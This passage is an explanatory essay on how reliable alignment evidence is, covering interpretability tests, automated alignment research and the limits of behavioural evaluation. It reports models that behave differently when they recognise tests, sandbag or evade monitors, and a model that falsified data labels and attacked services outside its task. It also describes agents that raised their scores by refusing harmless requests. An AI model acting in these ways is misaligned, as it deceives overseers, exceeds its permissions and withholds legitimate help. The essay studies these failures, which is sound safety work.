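Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) got related results without SAEs in *Persona Vectors*. They computed directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by subtracting average activations. The further training moved a model along one of these directions, the more of the trait it tended to show later (correlations of 0.76 to 0.97). Steering against the trait during use reduced it but could make the model less capable. Adding the trait's direction during training worked better, apparently because this reduced the pressure on the model to learn the trait itself. Inoculation prompting relies on much the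 same idea.

### A method that works for a disputed reason

Batch normalisation is not an alignment method, but it is a clear example of a technique that outlasted its explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in 2015 to speed up the training of neural networks. It rescales each quantity $x$ inside the network using its mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over a small batch of examples:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta,$$

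where the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that training is slow because every layer must keep adapting as the layers before it change, and that normalisation keeps each layer's inputs more stable. Their network matched the accuracy of an existing image classifier in 14 times fewer training steps.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation. They normalised the layers' inputs and then added random noise whose mean and variance kept changing. This made the inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation, yet the noisy network still trained faster than that network and almost as fast as one with normalisation and no added noise. They proposed instead that normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the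 weights change, so training can safely take larger steps.

Disproving the old explanation of batch normalisation was no reason to stop using it, because direct comparisons had shown that it speeds up training. But if an alignment method's outcome is hard to measure and the explanation for the method turns out to be wrong, there may be little other evidence in its favour.

### How many proposed ideas work?

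The successes and failures above do not give a useful success rate, because researchers seldom publish a method that fails at the first attempt, and a later test attracts more attention if it overturns a well-known result. Some cases are also hard to classify. For example, ROME succeeded as a way to edit facts but did not show that one should edit a fact where it is stored.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) comes closer to a fair sample, because people submitted ideas before anyone had tested them. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For seven of these failures, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also submitted a total of 30 ideas, and could spend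 up to eight hours on each.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The baseline is the model's score before the extra training. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, and it is zero if the model's score on any one benchmark does not improve. A method also gets zero if it clearly damages the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

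At least one human idea scored above zero on four of the seven failures, and every human idea scored zero on the other three. This is the nearest thing to a success rate for the human ideas. The ideas came from people who had published on the relevant problem, and they had passed an expert review. But the scoring is strict, since an idea that greatly improves two benchmarks and leaves a third unchanged still gets zero.

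In two runs of a week each on larger models, the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure at once. On a model with 32 billion weights, 116 of 340 attempts reduced all ten, and on one with 72 billion weights, 141 of 227 did. The agents could see earlier results and build on them, so these are not success rates for independent ideas. Some attempts improved their scores by making the model refuse harmless requests, and separate checks rejected many of these.

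The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' result is partly luck, because it is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the average human idea. But it also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, which suggests that the best human idea closed well over half the gap.

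That human proposal and the best agent method for reducing deception rested on nearly the same argument. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The agents also did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. When tests are quick and cheap, repeated testing may therefore matter more than a better initial argument.

Some obvious arguments did not lead to useful methods. For sycophancy, agents restricted to ordinary training on example answers closed at most 6.0% of the gap, whichever kinds of data they used, while unrestricted agents closed 26.4%. The unrestricted agents' best method steered the model away from sycophancy, then trained it on the answers it gave while steered. Each figure comes from a single run, but this is some evidence that internal directions can be useful as part of a method.

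Chen and colleagues checked how well the benchmarks track safe behaviour. Agents that optimised a single benchmark for hidden instructions closed 70.9% of the gap on it but only 2.0% on a second benchmark, and they worsened results on a third. Methods developed on several benchmarks did generalise to a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also did better in most simulated conversations, where another AI tried to provoke the failure. In the conversations testing for deception, though, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method with middling benchmark results scored 5.4, and the method with the best benchmark results scored 5.7. The difference between the two methods is within the margin of error, so the extra benchmark gains brought no visible improvement in safety.

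Scores for following instructions also fell with all ten reported methods, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12.0 points. Anthropic understates this in its summary, where it says the fixes did not degrade capabilities. The methods passed the capability check because it could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

The agents could make progress by trial and error because all ten problems already had benchmarks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment research can't be checked this way. Where neither people nor AI systems can reliably judge whether research is right, automated researchers may produce convincing work with errors that nobody notices, and developers may then wrongly believe they have aligned the next model.

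## How reliable are mechanistic explanations themselves?

Meng and colleagues found activations that carry a fact, but were partly wrong to infer from this where to edit it. A mechanistic argument can also fail earlier, because its account of the mechanism is false. Researchers can test accounts of a mechanism in several ways, and some that pass the easier tests fail the stricter ones.

### Removing and swapping parts of a model

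The simplest test is ablation, in which researchers disable a component by replacing its activation with a fixed value, then measure how much the model's output changes. Setting the activation to zero can disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the component's function, because the component may never output zero in normal use. Mean ablation is less disruptive because it uses the component's average activation over many texts.

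Activation patching replaces the activation with one from another input. Suppose a model has to continue "The key" with "is" or "are". Researchers run it on "The key" and on "The keys", and record what a component $e$ outputs each time. Then they run "The key" again but insert the component's activation from "The keys". The component's importance is

$$S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x)),$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the altered one, $M_e$ is the component's activation, and $Y$ measures how strongly the model prefers "is". If $Y$ falls from 4 to 1, then $S(e) = -3$, and the component probably carries information about whether the noun is singular. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used on the Space Needle, is the same procedure in reverse, since it restores an original activation in a damaged run.

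The score depends on the choice of $x'$. A patch from "The keys" tests for grammatical number, while a patch from an unrelated sentence would change many things at once.

### Self-repair

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant because later components may compensate for its loss. Wang and colleagues found this in 2022 when they studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some of the model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads took over much of the copying.

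Suppose that in a hypothetical model, head A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer. Head B adds nothing while A works, but adds 2.5 points if A fails. Ablating A alone lowers the score by only 0.5 and ablating B alone doesn't lower it, but ablating both lowers it by 3. A researcher who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

Testing combinations of components solves this problem for small groups, but the number of tests grows quickly. A hundred components form 4,950 pairs, and a backup may involve more than two components. Seeing little change after disabling a component suspected of causing harm is therefore weak evidence that the component is harmless.

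### Causal scrubbing

Patching can show that a component carries relevant information without showing what that information is. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a stricter test of a whole explanation at once in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. Any explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable, so researchers can swap them and check whether the model behaves as before.

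For example, suppose a model judges whether the brackets in a sequence are balanced, and researchers think one component only records whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The test has three steps:

1. Replace the component's activation with one from a different sequence that has the same answer to that question.
2. Replace the activations of all the components that supposedly don't matter with activations from random sequences.
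3. Measure how much of the model's performance survives.

A common measure is the share of the loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is its loss when its outputs are shuffled among the inputs. With losses of 1, 1.4 and 3, the explanation recovers 80%. If the component also records the length of the sequence and the model uses it, the swaps will disturb the length and the score will drop.

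Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* reports that the method helped refine explanations of a bracket classifier and of how a small language model continues repeated sequences. But an explanation can get a high average score and still fail on rare inputs, and two explanations that imply the same activation swaps get the same score.

### Would a random network pass the test?

Another way to check an explanation method is to apply it where there is nothing to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency maps this way. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its classification. The researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. Some methods' maps changed, as they should, but other methods, such as guided backpropagation, kept producing visually similar maps. Those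 maps looked convincing largely because they traced edges in the image, which doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applies the idea to SAEs and tests them on artificial data whose true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 true features, of which about 20 were active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

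When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features, so they were recoverable in that simpler setting. The other three designs still missed almost all of them while explaining about 67% of the variance.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model like Gemma 2 2B, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs on that model with SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The interpretability score in the table measures how accurately a language model can predict which texts activate a feature, given only a description of that feature. Guessing would score 0.5.

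| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SAE kept close to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because directions that stay "close to random" can still learn a lot. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A vector of length 1 can do this and still have a component of length 0.6 in a newly learned direction. That is large in this model's 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. SAEs with fixed random directions did clearly worse on some measures, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing. But they did well at probing, matching the ordinary SAE at 0.70 in one setting. With more than 70,000 features,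 some will match a concept by chance. High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

### Different data, different circuits

To explain a whole behaviour, researchers usually score the importance of every connection, average the scores over a set of prompts, and keep the most important ones as the circuit. According to *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, localise it, and contain no unnecessary parts. A circuit should also change little when researchers repeat the analysis on slightly different prompts.

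Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much circuits change when the prompts change, using three models and three standard tasks, including the name-completion task. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts by random sampling with replacement and searched for a circuit using each one. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56, the same as for two circuits of 25 connections that share 18. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

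Part of the variation comes from the model itself. On GPT-2 small, a connection's exactly calculated importance score typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. The fast approximations that researchers use on larger models raised this variation to more than the average.

The search settings also affected which circuit was found. In one Llama model, six of seven settings produced circuits for comparing years that disagreed with the model on 19 or 20% of inputs, but their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to a complete match. Researchers using different settings could report largely different circuits that fit the model about equally well.

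The results for the other two tasks are weaker evidence about good circuits. In that Llama model, the circuits' answers differed from the model's on at least 69% of inputs, so they were poor explanations regardless of their stability. Many were also tiny, and a name-completion circuit with six connections can lose much of its overlap when one connection changes. Méloux and colleagues add that the varying circuits may contain a stable core, which their measure could miss because it treats all connections as equally important. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets is above 0.8.

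### Important, readable and repairable, but not transferable

A component that reliably affects a model's output may still not have the role researchers assign to it. Suppose a head is active when a model adds two times of day. Researchers might call it an "addition head" if disabling it makes the answers worse, a probe can read the operation from its activation, and restoring the activation corrects the answers. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) adds a harder test. If the activation makes the model add, moving it into a subtraction prompt should make the model add there too.

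He worked with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights and five kinds of prompt, including arithmetic, dates and times. In one case he selected five heads in the model Qwen that mattered for calculations with times. Disabling them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cut its probability to about 15% of what it had been. On other kinds of prompt, the drop was at most 0.486. For the leading head, restoring its activations while the model read the prompt reversed 82% of the damage.

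Moving that head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. As a control, an activation from another subtraction prompt was used instead, and it raised the log-probability more, by 1.338. The head therefore seemed to carry general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add. Without the control, a researcher could easily have reported that the head encodes addition.

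None of the heads that Quirke put through the transfer test passed, though he ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type. He also checked that the test could detect a transferable state. A known task direction raised the success rate from 27% to 80% in an ambiguous prompt, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Because the subtraction prompts also contained an explicit request, the test may have missed real addition signals that were too weak to override it.

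A head can also help with addition without carrying an instruction to add that transfers to other contexts. The result counts against the claim that these heads select the operation, but it doesn't rule out other roles for them. The honesty penalty in the invented example relies on a similarly strong claim, that a single direction turns deception on or off across contexts.

### Several explanations for one network

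Better data would reduce some of these errors, but more than one explanation may still fit. In statistics, a quantity is non-identifiable if different values fit all the evidence equally well, and mechanistic explanations can have the same problem.

An invented network shows how. It takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, which are each 0 or 1, and has to answer 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This function is called XOR. The network has four neurons:

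$$n_1 = \max(0, a+b), \quad n_2 = \max(0, a+b-1),$$
$$n_3 = \max(0, a-b), \quad n_4 = \max(0, b-a).$$

It computes the score $n_1 - 2n_2 + n_3 + n_4$ and answers 1 if the score is above 0.5.

| $a, b$ | Full score | $n_1 - 2n_2$ | $n_3 + n_4$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who deletes $n_3$ and $n_4$ finds that every answer stays the same. She may conclude that the network checks whether at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are. A colleague who deletes $n_1$ and $n_2$ instead also finds no change, and concludes that the network looks for $a$ without $b$ or $b$ without $a$. Each two-neuron circuit gives the correct answer for every input, but the two circuits share no neurons and use different algorithms.

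The two explanations can imply different outputs for untested inputs. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, the first circuit gives a score of 0 and the second gives 2. Either explanation would also mislead someone trying to stop the network from computing XOR, because deleting one circuit leaves the other working. In this case, the researchers could test more combinations to find the full answer, which is that the network uses both circuits.

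Several mechanistic explanations can fit the same trained network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough that they could check every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping internal values, as in activation patching. Both algorithms predicted the effects of the swaps perfectly, and each could be matched to several different parts of the network.

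These networks are far smaller than a language model, and it is unclear how the problem changes with size. A language model handles much more varied inputs, which rule out more explanations, but it also has many more parts from which explanations can be built.

Philosophers disagree about whether there is a single right explanation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think there is. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps, not just its outputs, match the model's. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, deny that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. This is a reasonable standard for alignment, where people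 mostly need to know what a model will do and how to change it. But the problem still matters by this standard, because both explanations of the invented network predict its familiar answers and neither is enough to switch the behaviour off.

### Three proposed standards

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explanations of models could be used to evaluate them, but only if the explanations meet three standards:

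- **Falsifiability:** a targeted test or intervention could prove the claim wrong.
- **Reproducibility:** the method finds the same mechanism across runs, and small changes do not alter the result.
- **Predictability:** the explanation says in advance how the model will behave under new conditions.

An explanation of what a neuron does can fit the training data and be reproducible but still be wrong. For example, a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors might have a neuron that makes it choose masculine words in Spanish. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to any man. Both interpretations fit the training data, and researchers may be able to reproduce both. To choose between them, researchers need cases where the interpretations predict different things, such as a woman who is a doctor.

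Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods. One family, concept bottleneck models, first predicts concepts that experts have named, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then bases its answer on those concepts. "Attention" refers to explanations that show which words a model's attention heads give the most weight.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
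| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

SAEs are rated low on reproducibility because there is evidence that their features depend on the training data. In one case, a refusal feature found with chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text. The "yes" for probing seems generous, since probes can become less accurate on later versions of a model. A rating for a whole family of methods is also a poor guide to any particular explanation, which may have passed much stricter tests than the rest.

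### Stricter tests and simpler circuits

One response to these failures is that a young field should expect them. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest available measures. He argues that researchers therefore have to use weaker measures for now, but can make progress by moving to stronger ones as their methods improve. This is part of his case for trying to understand networks completely.

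His main evidence is a set of unusually simple circuits from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

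One circuit, with 12 parts and 9 connections, determines whether the model closes a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron detects a quotation mark, and another indicates its type. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark. Across the tasks, the circuits still worked when Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside them with average activations, but ablating the circuits themselves severely harmed performance.

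They also used a circuit to predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets should close a list, one model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i$$

In simplified form, $o_i$ is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and $d$ is its average over the tokens so far. A list inside another list has two opening brackets, so after 10 tokens $d = 0.2$, compared with 0.1 for a simple list. After 40 tokens the nested list gives only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a simple one. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is much stronger evidence than a plausible label for a neuron, because the failure might not have occurred.

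The successes are still narrow. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day per circuit. Gao acknowledges that replacing activations with averages is a weaker test than full causal scrubbing, and that randomly chosen neurons are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes beyond selected circuits and finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models have individual explanations, which is not true of ordinary models.

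Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The researchers have tried training a sparse model to imitate an existing ordinary model, so that the sparse model's circuits could explain the original, but they call the results preliminary.

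## What can behavioural tests of alignment not show?

Behavioural tests do not depend on explanations of a model's internals, which are often wrong. But a test covers a limited number of situations, and the model may detect that it is being tested. These limits matter most when a developer claims that a model lacks some dangerous property.

### Two models with the same test record

If a model with a hidden objective recognises every test and then behaves exactly like a model without one, test results cannot distinguish the two. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, conclude that good test performance cannot put an upper limit on a property that a model hides during testing.

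Probability makes the argument more exact. Let $H$ mean that the model hides the property, $L$ that it lacks it, and $R$ the test record. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(L \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid L)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(L)}.$$

If both models would certainly produce the same record, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the tests don't change the odds, however many there are.

Real models may hide an objective less perfectly. Suppose a model with a hidden objective fails a fraction $s$ of tests, and a model without one always passes. Then $n$ independent passes multiply the odds of a hidden objective by $(1-s)^n$. If $s$ is 1%, 300 passes reduce the odds to about a twentieth of what they were. If $s$ is 0.01%, they reduce the odds by only 3%. The value of a clean record therefore depends on how often a deceptive model would fail, which the record doesn't show.

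*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Meta's Llama 3 built to follow a different policy when it sees explicit signs of an evaluation. Standard tests could not distinguish it from an aligned model. Such a model is therefore possible, but its makers designed this one to pass, so the result provides little evidence about how likely ordinary training is to produce one.

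Tests of a model's current behaviour are also weak evidence about its behaviour after further training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that even unlimited testing of outputs cannot guarantee that a model will stay aligned after an update, because two models can agree on every input and still respond differently to the same training step. For example, a simple model could have two weights, $a$ and $b$, and output $abx$ for an input $x$. It always outputs 0 both when $a = 0$ and $b = 0$ and when $a = 0$ and $b = 5$, so before further training only someone who can see the weights can tell these two versions apart. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a training step towards a different output leaves the first version unchanged but moves the second away from 0.

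### Claims that tests can support

Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for the many useful claims that concern a model's outputs. If a model rates otherwise identical job applications differently depending on the applicant's name, the difference in ratings is the bias, and researchers can measure it without looking inside the model. Claims that a model has a capability are also fairly safe, because solving a hard, previously unseen problem demonstrates the ability to solve it.

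A model's failure to solve a problem doesn't show that it can't, because it may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a mathematical theory on the assumption that capabilities can be "concealed but not counterfeited", meaning that a model can imitate a less capable one in an evaluation but not a more capable one. This assumption is reasonable if the test questions are new, but a model that has memorised the answers can look more capable than it is.

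Their theory also describes when evaluations are still useful despite sandbagging. In one simplified example, a developer tests a model and then decides which actions to permit. Evaluations can screen out misaligned models if more capable models have preferences closer to the developer's. If their preferences are instead further from the developer's, testing achieves nothing, and the best policy is to give every model the same permissions. Nobody knows which case applies to future AI systems.

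Behavioural tests give the least support to claims that something is absent, such as claims that a model has no hidden objective or would never deceive its users.

### What a thousand passes can establish

Sampling would limit the conclusions even if no model ever hid anything. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent test, the probability that it passes $n$ in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

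$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. That would be excellent for spelling mistakes, but an assistant that handles 10 million tasks a day could fail 30,000 times a day without exceeding it. A failure that occurred once in a billion tasks would happen about every 100 days, and it would take 3 billion passes to rule out a higher rate.

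Drug trials have the same limitation. CAST detected its excess deaths because they were common. If the drugs had killed only one patient in 10,000, there would have been a 93% chance of no such deaths among the 730 patients who took them.

A small test can easily miss a rare failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI systems. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run the test on Astra only 100 times, there would have been an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

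When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. This puts the upper bound on its falsification rate at 0.015%, but only for that task with that explanation. Without the explanation, the observed rate on the same task was more than ten times this bound.

The formula also requires the tests to be independent. Suppose 1,000 passes come from 50 scenarios with 20 runs each, and the scenario alone determines whether the model fails. The tester then has only 50 independent results, and the upper bound is about 6%. OpenAI warns of a similar problem with a test in which Astra could cheat by attacking computer services outside its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, but the test covers only two such services.

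Even a large, varied set of tests can leave out situations that occur in deployment. Suppose 1% of real tasks are of a kind that nobody tested, and the model fails on half of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, even if it never fails on the kinds of task that were tested. Running more tests of those same kinds would not reveal the failures.

### How often do models recognise tests?

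Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could make its behaviour in tests differ systematically from its behaviour in deployment. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish evaluations from ordinary use much better than chance. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025) reported that signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run.

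Newer models more often express awareness of being tested. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo said that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI found still more signs of this awareness in the next version of Astra.

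Anthropic also found significantly more of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a large rise too, according to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Mowshowitz found evidence both for and against the awareness having affected the results.

These figures mostly count what models write in their chain of thought, the reasoning text they produce before answering. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and a model that does mention a test may still behave as it otherwise would. The figures are therefore better evidence that models can recognise tests than of how much this recognition distorts the results.

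A model can behave worse when it knows it is being tested, although people usually worry that it will behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real coding work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones.

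The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. The study matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and it does not show that awareness always makes models look worse. It does show that developers can't correct for awareness just by assuming that models behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

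The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) faced this uncertainty when it tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges. In 60 of 499 runs that did not specify whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked simulated software projects outside the challenge. It often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is much less worrying. But UK AISI notes that other developers' models have acted outside their permitted scope after wrongly calling parts of an environment simulated, so a model that believes its targets are simulated may still be attacking real systems.

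### Do results on model organisms carry over?

Researchers can check whether a test would catch a hidden flaw by trying it on model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted flaw, and counting how often it finds that flaw and how often it raises a false alarm. Missing the planted flaw is good evidence that the test can miss flaws, but a test that finds it may still miss a flaw that nobody planted.

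Researchers usually create model organisms by briefly training them on examples of the bad behaviour. The resulting flaw may be unusually easy to find, because it is narrow and the researchers know what triggers it. A flaw that developed during months of ordinary training might be connected with many of the model's abilities and have no simple trigger. But a planted flaw could also be harder to find than a natural one, if the researchers trained the model to conceal it. A test that finds 19 of 20 planted flaws therefore may not find 95% of natural ones.

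Medical researchers have the same difficulty with animals. Macaques infected with MERS, for example, got only mildly ill. For AI, letting the flaw arise more naturally helps, as Anthropic did when its model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. But the researchers still chose the tasks and made cheating possible.

OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught and could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage, but mostly when instructed to. These experiments show that Astra is capable of such behaviour, but they leave open whether it would behave this way unprompted.

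### A trial that disagreed with the benchmarks

A controlled test on people shows why benchmarks need checking and why careful checks may come too late. By early 2025, AI systems were outperforming biologists on written tests. According to a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The risk that AI helps people make biological weapons depends partly on whether beginners can turn such knowledge into successful laboratory work, and this was still unclear.

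*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 beginners. One group of 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks representing the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing all three core tasks, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

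Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, so both groups did much worse than expected, and the predicted advantage for AI did not appear.

But so few people succeeded that the trial provides little evidence of how much AI helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.25-fold advantage the forecasters expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some results suggested a benefit. On the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059), and the AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis devised after the trial estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times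 as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

Benchmarks may have been misleading because experts write the questions, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Some skills are also hard to explain in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and 40% of the group with AI never uploaded an image to it.

The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. One of the people who ran the trial wrote in the METR post that four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from newer systems.

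Evidence on newer models is quicker to collect but less rigorous. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an Anthropic exercise from November 2026 in which 13 of 16 participants on one biology task said they could not have finished it in 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. The exercise had no comparison group, and participants' opinions can be a poor guide to how much a model helped. In the 2025 trial, people who used AI came to think it less helpful over time, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

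### The cost and danger of testing

The biology trial cost \$1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The METR post argues that skilled staff are harder to find than the money, since one leading biology benchmark cost even more, an estimated \$2.9 million. It proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use for each release. Newly released models would then go months without a trial, so the post limits the proposal to cases where developers can still tighten safeguards after a release.

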